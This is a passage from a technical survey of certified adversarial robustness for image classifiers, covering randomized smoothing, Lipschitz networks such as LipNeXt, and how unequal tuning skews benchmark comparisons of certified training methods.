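To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider the base classifier that is most vulnerable to attack, given p. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The most vulnerable classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ and is wrong everywhere beyond it. For noisy copies of x to fall on the correct side with probability p, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, which is 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. If the attack moves the centre less than this distance, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the correct side.

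The proof uses no information about f except p, so it works for a network of any size or architecture. It also gives the largest radius provable from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond that radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
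2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of copies limits the radius even when f never makes a mistake. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because with any smaller p the chance of n identical answers would be below α. For 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of copies.

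| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A million copies would take about 18 minutes and raise the maximum certified radius by only 0.26. Extra copies help even less when the classifier does not give every copy the same label. If it gives 99% of 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is within 0.02 of the 1.16 that unlimited sampling would give.

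A larger σ raises the maximum radius in proportion, but f then has to classify noisier images. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images for this reason, and clean accuracy still fell as σ increased. These are their ImageNet results:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

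The certified figures come from 500 images, so sampling error is up to about 4 points either way. Cohen and colleagues list 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5. This is probably an error, because the maximum radius for σ = 0.5 with their usual settings is 1.91. The figure more likely comes from the network with σ = 1.

The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so at α = 0.001, about ten of 10,000 certificates could be invalid. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering α would require many more noisy copies. The second point seems overstated. When all copies agree, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, because (10⁻⁶)^(1/200,000) equals (10⁻³)^(1/100,000).

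In practice, nobody can exactly run the ideal classifier g that the certificate describes. A deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the image and abstains if the result is too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who moves an image almost to the edge of its certified radius can also make the vote nearly even and force the system to abstain. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it applies only to g.

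### Lipschitz networks

A network is L-Lipschitz if its vector of logits never moves more than L times as far as its input, with both distances in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by a margin M. The attacker reduces the margin most efficiently by lowering the correct logit and raising the rival's by the same amount. If each moves by a, the margin shrinks by 2a while the logit vector moves a distance of √2·a. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The prediction cannot change within a radius of

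R = M / (√2·L)

For example, if L = 1 and the two largest logits are 1.4 and 1.0, the radius is 0.4/1.414, or 0.283. This is just enough for a certificate at 72/255 (0.282). The calculation takes a single run of the network and has no failure probability.

Chiron and colleagues point out that rescaling the logits multiplies the margin and L by the same factor, so this radius does not change. The rescaling that made PGD fail therefore does not affect a Lipschitz certificate.

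Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, so researchers instead multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The product is always valid but can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

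Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. The network also needs nonlinear steps that shrink distances as little as possible. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases the differences between negative inputs, so Lipschitz networks often take absolute values or sort pairs of numbers instead.

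Limiting the Lipschitz constant L involves a trade-off, because a network with a small L cannot change its output sharply between similar images of different classes. Rescaling the logits after training does not help, so researchers have to choose the trade-off during training. Chiron and colleagues automate the choice using the network's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. After each epoch, they find the factor T for which dividing the logits by T gives the best calibration, then divide L by T. This tightens the limit for an overconfident network and loosens it for an underconfident one. They also add an adjustable offset to the loss to produce calibrated networks at different points on the trade-off.

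### LipNeXt

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, because an ordinary update adds a small matrix to the weights and the sum is generally not orthogonal. Earlier Lipschitz networks usually computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights, with operations such as matrix inverses that take a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead update the orthogonal matrix X directly:

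X ← X · exp(A)

where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Training steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually replace exp(A) with the first few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. At most, one of these smallest steps stretches a vector by about two parts in ten million. The errors can accumulate, so at the end of each epoch Hu and colleagues replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

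LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some feature channels one position up, down, left or right, wrapping them around at the edges. Shifting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves all distances. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The following CIFAR-10 results use ℓ2 radii. Only the last row includes training on generated images.

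| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

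Without generated images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues name it as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but SLL also beats LipNeXt at this radius. As they note, AOL's clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than LipNeXt's, so comparing one configuration of each does not settle which method is better at large radii.

The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Training with generated images reverses this, and LipNeXt then leads at every radius. However, its advantage over BRONet at 108/255 is only 1.3 points, and it has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet.

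LipNeXt also does well on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, with generated images, it reaches 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% certified accuracy at the same three radii. On TinyImageNet, without generated images, it reaches 45.5% clean accuracy and 35.0%, 25.9% and 18.0% certified accuracy.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, compared with at most 86 million for the earlier Lipschitz networks in their comparison. The largest LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use for this result. At radius 1, a separate two-billion-parameter network has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, while the best earlier Lipschitz network has 14.2% certified accuracy.

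Smoothing still does much better at that radius. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network certified 37% of images at radius 1, with 57% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison includes only Lipschitz networks, so it doesn't show this gap. LipNeXt has the advantage of needing only one run of the network per certificate, while smoothing needs 100,000.

Scaling up may narrow the gap. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 layers, where certified accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 26.8% at 128 layers.

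### Certificates in different norms

LipNeXt's 81.7% and AD-CERT's 65.08% on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly because they cover different sets of changes. LipNeXt's certificate covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 36/255. This is enough to change one pixel value by 36 levels out of 255, or 1,296 values by one level each, since √1,296 = 36. AD-CERT's certificate, at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, covers changes of up to two levels to every value.

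A certificate in one norm does imply one in the other, at a smaller radius. If an attacker changes all d values by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the whole ℓ∞ box only up to r/√d. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the conversions are:

| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 |
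| 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| 443/255 | 8/255 |

A guarantee of 0.65/255 has no practical use for ordinary image files, where pixel values change in steps of 1/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees only an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, because changing one pixel value by 9/255 moves the image outside the certified region.

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 converts to a lower bound of 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at the slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This comparison does not show that LipNeXt is less robust, because a direct ℓ∞ analysis of LipNeXt might certify more images.

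Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, used this conversion to get ℓ∞ certificates from smoothing. They trained a 110-layer network using TRADES with Gaussian noise added to the inputs and an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255. The IBP-trained network they compared it with had 50.0% certified accuracy.

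This result matters for adversarial training because verifiers can prove almost nothing about networks from ordinary PGD training, while smoothing can certify a deep adversarially trained network if it has also learned to handle noise. AD-CERT has since exceeded the result by about 2.5 points with a much smaller network, and its guarantee has no failure probability.

To certify an image, the classifier must assign the same class to nearly all of its noisy copies. Blum and colleagues used σ = 0.12, so a radius of 0.435 requires Φ⁻¹(p) to be about 3.62. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, an image qualifies only if the classifier assigns a different class to at most three copies.

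### Smoothing in high dimensions

The factor √d becomes a bigger problem as images get larger. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 through ℓ2 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, σ = 1 already reduced clean accuracy to 44%.

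Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Laplace noise does give a guarantee for ℓ1, but two papers from 2020 proved that changing the noise cannot help much for ℓ∞.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. If each of the d values gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise partly cancels in the sum and has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by εd, which outweighs the noise once ε is around σ/√d. A certificate that relies only on class probabilities must also hold for this classifier, so its ℓ∞ radius cannot be much larger than σ/√d.

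For two classes, Kumar and colleagues prove an upper limit of σ/√(2d(1 − p)) on the certified ℓ∞ radius for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent across pixels. At p = 0.99, noise of this kind can therefore certify at most about three times the radius that Gaussian noise gives. Some distributions do much worse. If the noise is uniform between two limits, the maximum ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 it is below 0.15/255.

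Blum and colleagues proved a similar limit that also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. The noise must hide every shift the attacker can make, and a shift to a corner of the ℓ∞ box has length ε√d. The attacker has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts of nearly this length, so the noise must spread widely in all those directions. The noise variance in at least 99% of pixels must therefore grow in proportion to d.

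Their formula also gives a minimum noise level. If g must be robust at ε = 8/255 wherever its top class leads by more than 0.5 in probability, the noise must have a standard deviation, averaged over the pixels, of at least 0.087 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. These minimums are far below what Gaussian smoothing needs, partly because Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image. That depends on how much noise a classifier can tolerate, which also grows with resolution because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. In their own experiment, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same, even though the largest images had four times as many dimensions.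 Enlarging an image adds no detail, so this is the most favourable case. For real high-resolution photographs, their conclusion depends on whether the tolerable noise grows as fast as √d.

Both proofs concern certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier, so a method that used more information about the network could avoid the limits. Blum and colleagues also suggest compressing images to fewer dimensions before adding noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) still listed high dimension among the obstacles to using smoothing on larger inputs.

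### What certificates leave out

A certificate can fail to cover even invisible changes to an image. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 55.4/255, so a certificate at radius 36/255 does not cover it. On ImageNet the same change has a length of about 1.52, which is outside even a smoothing certificate at radius 1. Most networks will classify a slightly brighter image correctly, but these certificates provide no evidence of this.

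The proofs also treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation. In the Lipschitz example above, the margin of 0.4 exceeds the minimum for a certificate at 72/255 by only 0.0007. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. A single rounding near 0.4 can then cause an error of up to about 0.001, so a certificate computed in bfloat16 could be wrong. Rounding also makes the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, L could rise from 1 to as much as 1.03, and the true guarantee would be about 3% smaller. A careful implementation can bound these errors and subtract the bound from the margin. Smoothing has a similar problem because a computer's random numbers only approximate Gaussian noise.

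Certified accuracy is also an average over test images and may not carry over to other kinds of image. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the share of images with correct, certified predictions could be much lower than on the old test set, and the certificates would not show this. A network could also give a confident, certifiably stable answer to an image that belongs to none of its classes.

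Massena and colleagues' method depends on a similar assumption. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It then enlarges the set using the network's Lipschitz constant, so that the guarantee holds under any attack within ε. The guarantee requires that, before any attack, the calibration data and later inputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This condition fails if the later images are of a different kind from the calibration images.

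Massena and colleagues found an error in an earlier theorem about how often ordinary conformal sets contain the correct label under attack, and a later paper had repeated it. They describe the error as a form of overfitting and fix it by using a separate set of evaluation data.

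## Comparing training methods under equal tuning

Attacks and certificates both measure a trained network, and its score depends on the random seed and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training) as well as the data and architecture. To compare two training algorithms fairly, researchers therefore also have to average over seeds and tune both algorithms with equal care.

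Unequal tuning can make an algorithm look better when it isn't. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and the scores of reasonable configurations scatter around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team that tries 100 configurations of its own algorithm and reports the best can expect a score about 1.25 points above the mean. If it compares this with one typical score for the other algorithm, its own will appear better about 99% of the time.

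### DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform on which they re-implemented many attacks and defences to compare them directly. On CIFAR-10, a weak early form of adversarial training had the highest "average security", ahead of PGD training. In earlier tests with strong attacks, PGD training had done better.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) identifies three differences between DEEPSEC's PGD training and the original. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images instead of adversarial images alone, used a small network although the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. Carlini specifies in a draft that the 83 epochs refer to the original MNIST model, so the comparison does not show how much training the CIFAR-10 model lacked.

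Carlini says only that these differences may explain the ranking. He did not retrain the model with the right settings, and DEEPSEC's tests had other faults that could have produced the same ranking. Ling and colleagues computed the attacks on an undefended network and ran the resulting images on the defended ones, which tests only whether adversarial examples transfer. They also averaged the results over attacks and threat models.

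They also replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended network, so a weak attack was tested on 134 images and a stronger version of it on 1,000. As a result, the weak attack appeared to fool the PGD-trained network more often (39% of the time) than the stronger one did (16.3%).

DEEPSEC reported no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much noise, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. Carlini's own implementation of FGSM succeeded 66% of the time on the same network, almost five standard deviations above that average, so DEEPSEC's version was almost certainly faulty.

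Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in the DEEPSEC platform and found a significant flaw in each. Running every method on one platform therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison. Researchers first need to check that each re-implementation reproduces the original results.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Even a correct implementation of PGD training can give a misleading baseline if it runs for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error on the test images reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then began to rise while robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets and in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

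Adversarial training can run past its best point. Early stopping remedies this by keeping the network weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on a held-out validation set. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping could match the gains of almost every later improvement to the algorithm, including TRADES. Many papers had therefore compared a new method with PGD training that had run too long.

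In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that papers on adversarial training used different values for basic settings unrelated to the methods they proposed, such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which exceeds the gains reported for most new methods. After Pang and colleagues retuned these settings, TRADES did better than several newer methods.

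A weak PGD baseline may also have affected *CTBENCH*, the 2025 benchmark of certified training. Mao and colleagues report 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD training at 8/255, compared with 36.11% under attack for SABR, and conclude that certified training can beat PGD training at large radii. But 35.93% is too low to represent what adversarial training can do with this network. They also report 42.48% for EDAC, a variant of PGD training designed to generalise better, at almost the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher has the same architecture and reached 41.99%, though with about 5 points less clean accuracy. Robust overfitting may explain the low PGD score, since Mao and colleagues trained for 240 epochs at this radius.

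### Retuning certified training in one library

CTBENCH was built mainly to compare certified training methods. Earlier papers had often copied competing methods' published scores, even when the verifier and time limit differed, and reported the best of three random seeds. Mao and colleagues re-implemented six methods in one library and used the same seven-layer network, verifier, time limit and fixed seed for all of them.

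Mao and colleagues found errors in earlier code for batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Some programs used one set of statistics for the clean part of the loss and another for the robust part. The two parts were therefore computed on slightly different networks, so researchers could not train on a mixture of the two losses. Mao and colleagues corrected this and searched a grid of hyperparameters for each method to find the highest certified accuracy.

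Certified accuracy rose for most methods, and the lead of recent methods over plain IBP shrank:

| Setting | Best recent method's lead over IBP, as published | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |

Much of the apparent progress at the larger radii was therefore due to a poorly tuned baseline. At 2/255, most of the lead remains.

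The effects of better tuning and better code are hard to separate, because corrections to the code allowed settings that had not worked before. Mao and colleagues separated them in one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same hyperparameters gave 93.18% in the new library, and retuning raised this to 93.80%, so almost all of the gain came from tuning.

The code made a much bigger difference in a test on a five-layer network. Mao and colleagues took hyperparameters tuned for the seven-layer network and ran them both in their own library and in the code from the MTL-IBP paper:

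| Method | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP paper's code | Certified accuracy, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.81% | 92.88% |
| SABR | 90.87% | 92.62% |
| MTL-IBP | 91.45% | 92.49% |

With the older code, MTL-IBP beats IBP by almost 10 points, but in CTBENCH, IBP is slightly ahead. This does not prove that the older code was worse, because the hyperparameters may suit the library in which Mao and colleagues tuned them. But since the ranking reverses when the code changes, it does not reflect the algorithms alone.

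Mao and colleagues also retrained each method with three seeds. On CIFAR-10, the main results are higher than the three-seed averages in nine of twelve cases, as one would expect if tuning had favoured configurations that did well by chance with one seed. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the main results (35.41%), but STAPS, a method related to SABR, has the highest three-seed average (35.32%, against 35.23% for MTL-IBP). These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds.

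### Comparing Pareto fronts

Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered clean accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy over its published result but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of accuracy matters.

Kaulen and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing Pareto fronts. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of the configurations that no other configuration of that method dominates. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP as follows:

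1. Train networks with ten random configurations. Measure their clean accuracy, and estimate their certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the hyperparameters.
3. Use the model to choose the configuration that should extend the front most, train it, and update the model. Continue until there have been 100 trials.
4. Run the whole search with three random seeds and combine the fronts.
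5. Remove near-duplicates and run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks.

Each method gets 300 trials on each benchmark. The search covers 12 to 14 hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the training radius and the length of each training phase. It also sets minimum accuracies to avoid spending time on networks that are robust but too inaccurate to be useful, or accurate but almost impossible to certify.

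All results in the table use the same seven-layer architecture, except the original CROWN-IBP result, which used a different one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations from each front alongside the earlier results, and the table shows the one from each pair with higher certified accuracy.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Original result | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
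|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
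| SABR, 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was 9.3 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy in the original results, and the search narrows that gap to 3.6 points. Plain IBP closes much less of its gap and is still 8.6 points behind. At 8/255, all four methods are within a point of each other in certified accuracy, and each contributes to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy does.

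Even the CTBENCH grid left CROWN-IBP badly tuned at 2/255. The configuration in the table has 8.7 points more clean accuracy and 3.8 points more certified accuracy than CTBENCH's. It keeps more than 60% of the loss's weight on unaltered images throughout training, whereas the CTBENCH grid allowed at most 30%. Kaulen and colleagues also used a slower version of CROWN-IBP that works better on CIFAR-10, so the gain isn't due to tuning alone.

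The change for SABR on TinyImageNet is even larger. At 1/255, the original result was 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy, and CTBENCH raised these only to 30.58% and 20.96%. Kaulen and colleagues found a configuration with 40.61% and 28.86%. SABR had looked far worse than MTL-IBP in both earlier comparisons, but it is now slightly ahead on clean accuracy and about 2 points behind on certified accuracy.

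No method is best in every setting, and at 2/255 the choice between SABR and MTL-IBP depends on whether the goal is certified accuracy alone or the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Among the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, at 64.61% against 64.49% for SABR. But another SABR configuration has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, a sum 1.7 points higher than that of any listed MTL-IBP configuration. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, while the researchers who introduced MTL-IBP tuned for the sum. Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers do not report the tuning objective or procedure.

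The fronts may still understate MTL-IBP's performance, because the search ranks networks using a fast verifier. In CTBENCH, bounds of this kind certified 54.57% of images for the IBP network at 2/255, while complete verification certified 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, the fast bounds certified 23.31% and complete verification certified 64.41%. Kaulen and colleagues also used the tighter CROWN bounds, but the fast and complete rankings had a correlation of only 0.33 across the ten MTL-IBP networks they verified completely at this radius. The search could therefore have missed some of the best MTL-IBP configurations.

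The AD-CERT results show how these fronts change the assessment of a new method. At 2/255, its certified accuracy of 65.08% beats the original MTL-IBP result by 1.8 points, but the best MTL-IBP configuration from the later search by only 0.5 points, at about the same clean accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT beats the best MTL-IBP configuration by 0.1 points in certified accuracy and 1.8 points in clean accuracy. AD-CERT may well be a real improvement, and tuning it in the same way might increase its lead, but showing this would require a front for AD-CERT too.

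### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training commonly choose hyperparameters using the test images and then report accuracy on those same images. The more configurations they try, the more likely the best one is to suit those images by chance. This inflates the scores and favours whichever method received the most tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main results so that they could compare them with earlier work. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, tuning on a fifth of the training images and keeping the test images for the final evaluation. At 2/255, the new fronts were worse than the original ones for every method, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. The size of the effect is less certain, because the second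 search also left fewer images for training, which would lower accuracy by itself.

Even with a validation set, the results of a single training run depend partly on chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search. When they later retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some dominated others on the same front. They treat differences of less than 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant, 0.5 being the largest standard deviation between seeds. That is a sensible minimum, but two single runs would often differ by more than that by chance.

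In adversarial training, the random seed can matter far more. In the TRADES experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues, changing the seed alone halved accuracy under AutoAttack, so a paper that reports a single run could present either accuracy as the result for TRADES.

### The cost of fair tuning

All of this takes a lot of computation. The times below are from Kaulen and colleagues, summed here over the four methods. Each search or verification job ran on one Nvidia H100, a powerful graphics processor.

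| Benchmark | Hyperparameter search | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 hours | 3,883 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 hours | 1,605 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 hours | 1,714 hours |

The total for four methods and one architecture is about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single processor. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements could restrict this research to groups with large computing clusters.

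Verification is the easier part to shorten. As with SABR, a 100-second limit at 2/255 was enough to find nearly the same best MTL-IBP configurations, and it cut verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than tenfold, but their figures give a factor of about six for MTL-IBP and seven for SABR. On TinyImageNet, they needed a 250-second limit, which roughly halved the time. Researchers can use short limits to choose configurations and keep the long limit for the few networks whose certified accuracy they intend to publish.

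Reducing the number of trials does more harm. Fifty trials per seed usually gave a good approximation of the front, but some improvements appeared only after 75. Simpler searches can help if a good configuration is already known. Kaulen and colleagues took the published configuration of MTL-IBP and varied only α, the weight on its IBP loss, over 20 values. The resulting front was competitive with that of the full search, though the full search did better in places at 2/255. This approach relies on earlier tuning of the same method, so it is less useful for a new one.

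Ordinary adversarial training does not require complete verification, but the networks at the top of the leaderboards are much larger. Based on Habibi and colleagues' estimate of the computation used for the CIFAR-10 leader, 300 trials at that scale would need about 4 × 10²³ operations. A benchmark of adversarial training algorithms would therefore have to use smaller networks, and its ranking might not hold for networks as large as the leaders.

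Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons in randomized smoothing research are also unfair, because papers use different architectures, training procedures and noise. They suggest a similar benchmark for this research.

### What a benchmark of algorithms should fix

These studies suggest that a fair benchmark should fix the following for every algorithm:

- The training data, including any generated images, and a separate validation set for tuning. The test images should play no part until the final evaluation.
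- The threat model and the test, whether that is an attack suite or a verifier with a set time limit and hardware.
- A range of architectures.
- The search procedure and its budget, with a public record of every configuration tried.
- The number of seeds for the final networks, with the mean and spread of their scores.

The benchmark should not fix the loss, learning rate, weight decay, stopping point, training radius or the method's own hyperparameters, because the best values depend on the method and the radius. For example, Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 should keep a large weight on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds at radius 2/255 but move almost entirely to IBP bounds at 8/255. Using the same weighting at both radii would handicap the method at one of them.

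The result should be a Pareto front for each algorithm. If one front is above another everywhere by more than the variation between seeds, its algorithm is better under the conditions tested. If the fronts cross, as those of SABR and MTL-IBP do, which algorithm is better depends on the level of clean accuracy.

A serious objection is that any fixed budget or architecture favours some methods. Kaulen and colleagues measured each front during the search by the area it covers on a plot of clean against certified accuracy. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP covered less area than MTL-IBP after 10 trials (0.143 against 0.152) but more after 100 (0.207 against 0.203), so their ranking depended on the budget. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but a method with more hyperparameters, or more sensitive ones, will generally need more trials to reach its best results.

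Methods given the same number of trials can also use different amounts of computation. At 2/255, tuning IBP took 96 hours and tuning CROWN-IBP took 318. In 318 hours, IBP could have had more than three times as many trials.

Architecture complicates the comparison in a similar way. In a preliminary test of five network sizes at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that a wide seven-layer network generally did very well, but more than half of SABR's combined front came from the standard width. The MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts each included a five-layer network. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks because they are easier to verify.

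A benchmark can reduce these biases by publishing results for several architectures and at several budgets, measured in trials and hours. Readers could then see whether a method's lead depends on one choice of architecture or budget. But each extra architecture requires another search. For the four methods at 2/255, a search with complete verification took Kaulen and colleagues almost 4,800 hours on the standard network alone.

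## What theorems say about adversarial training

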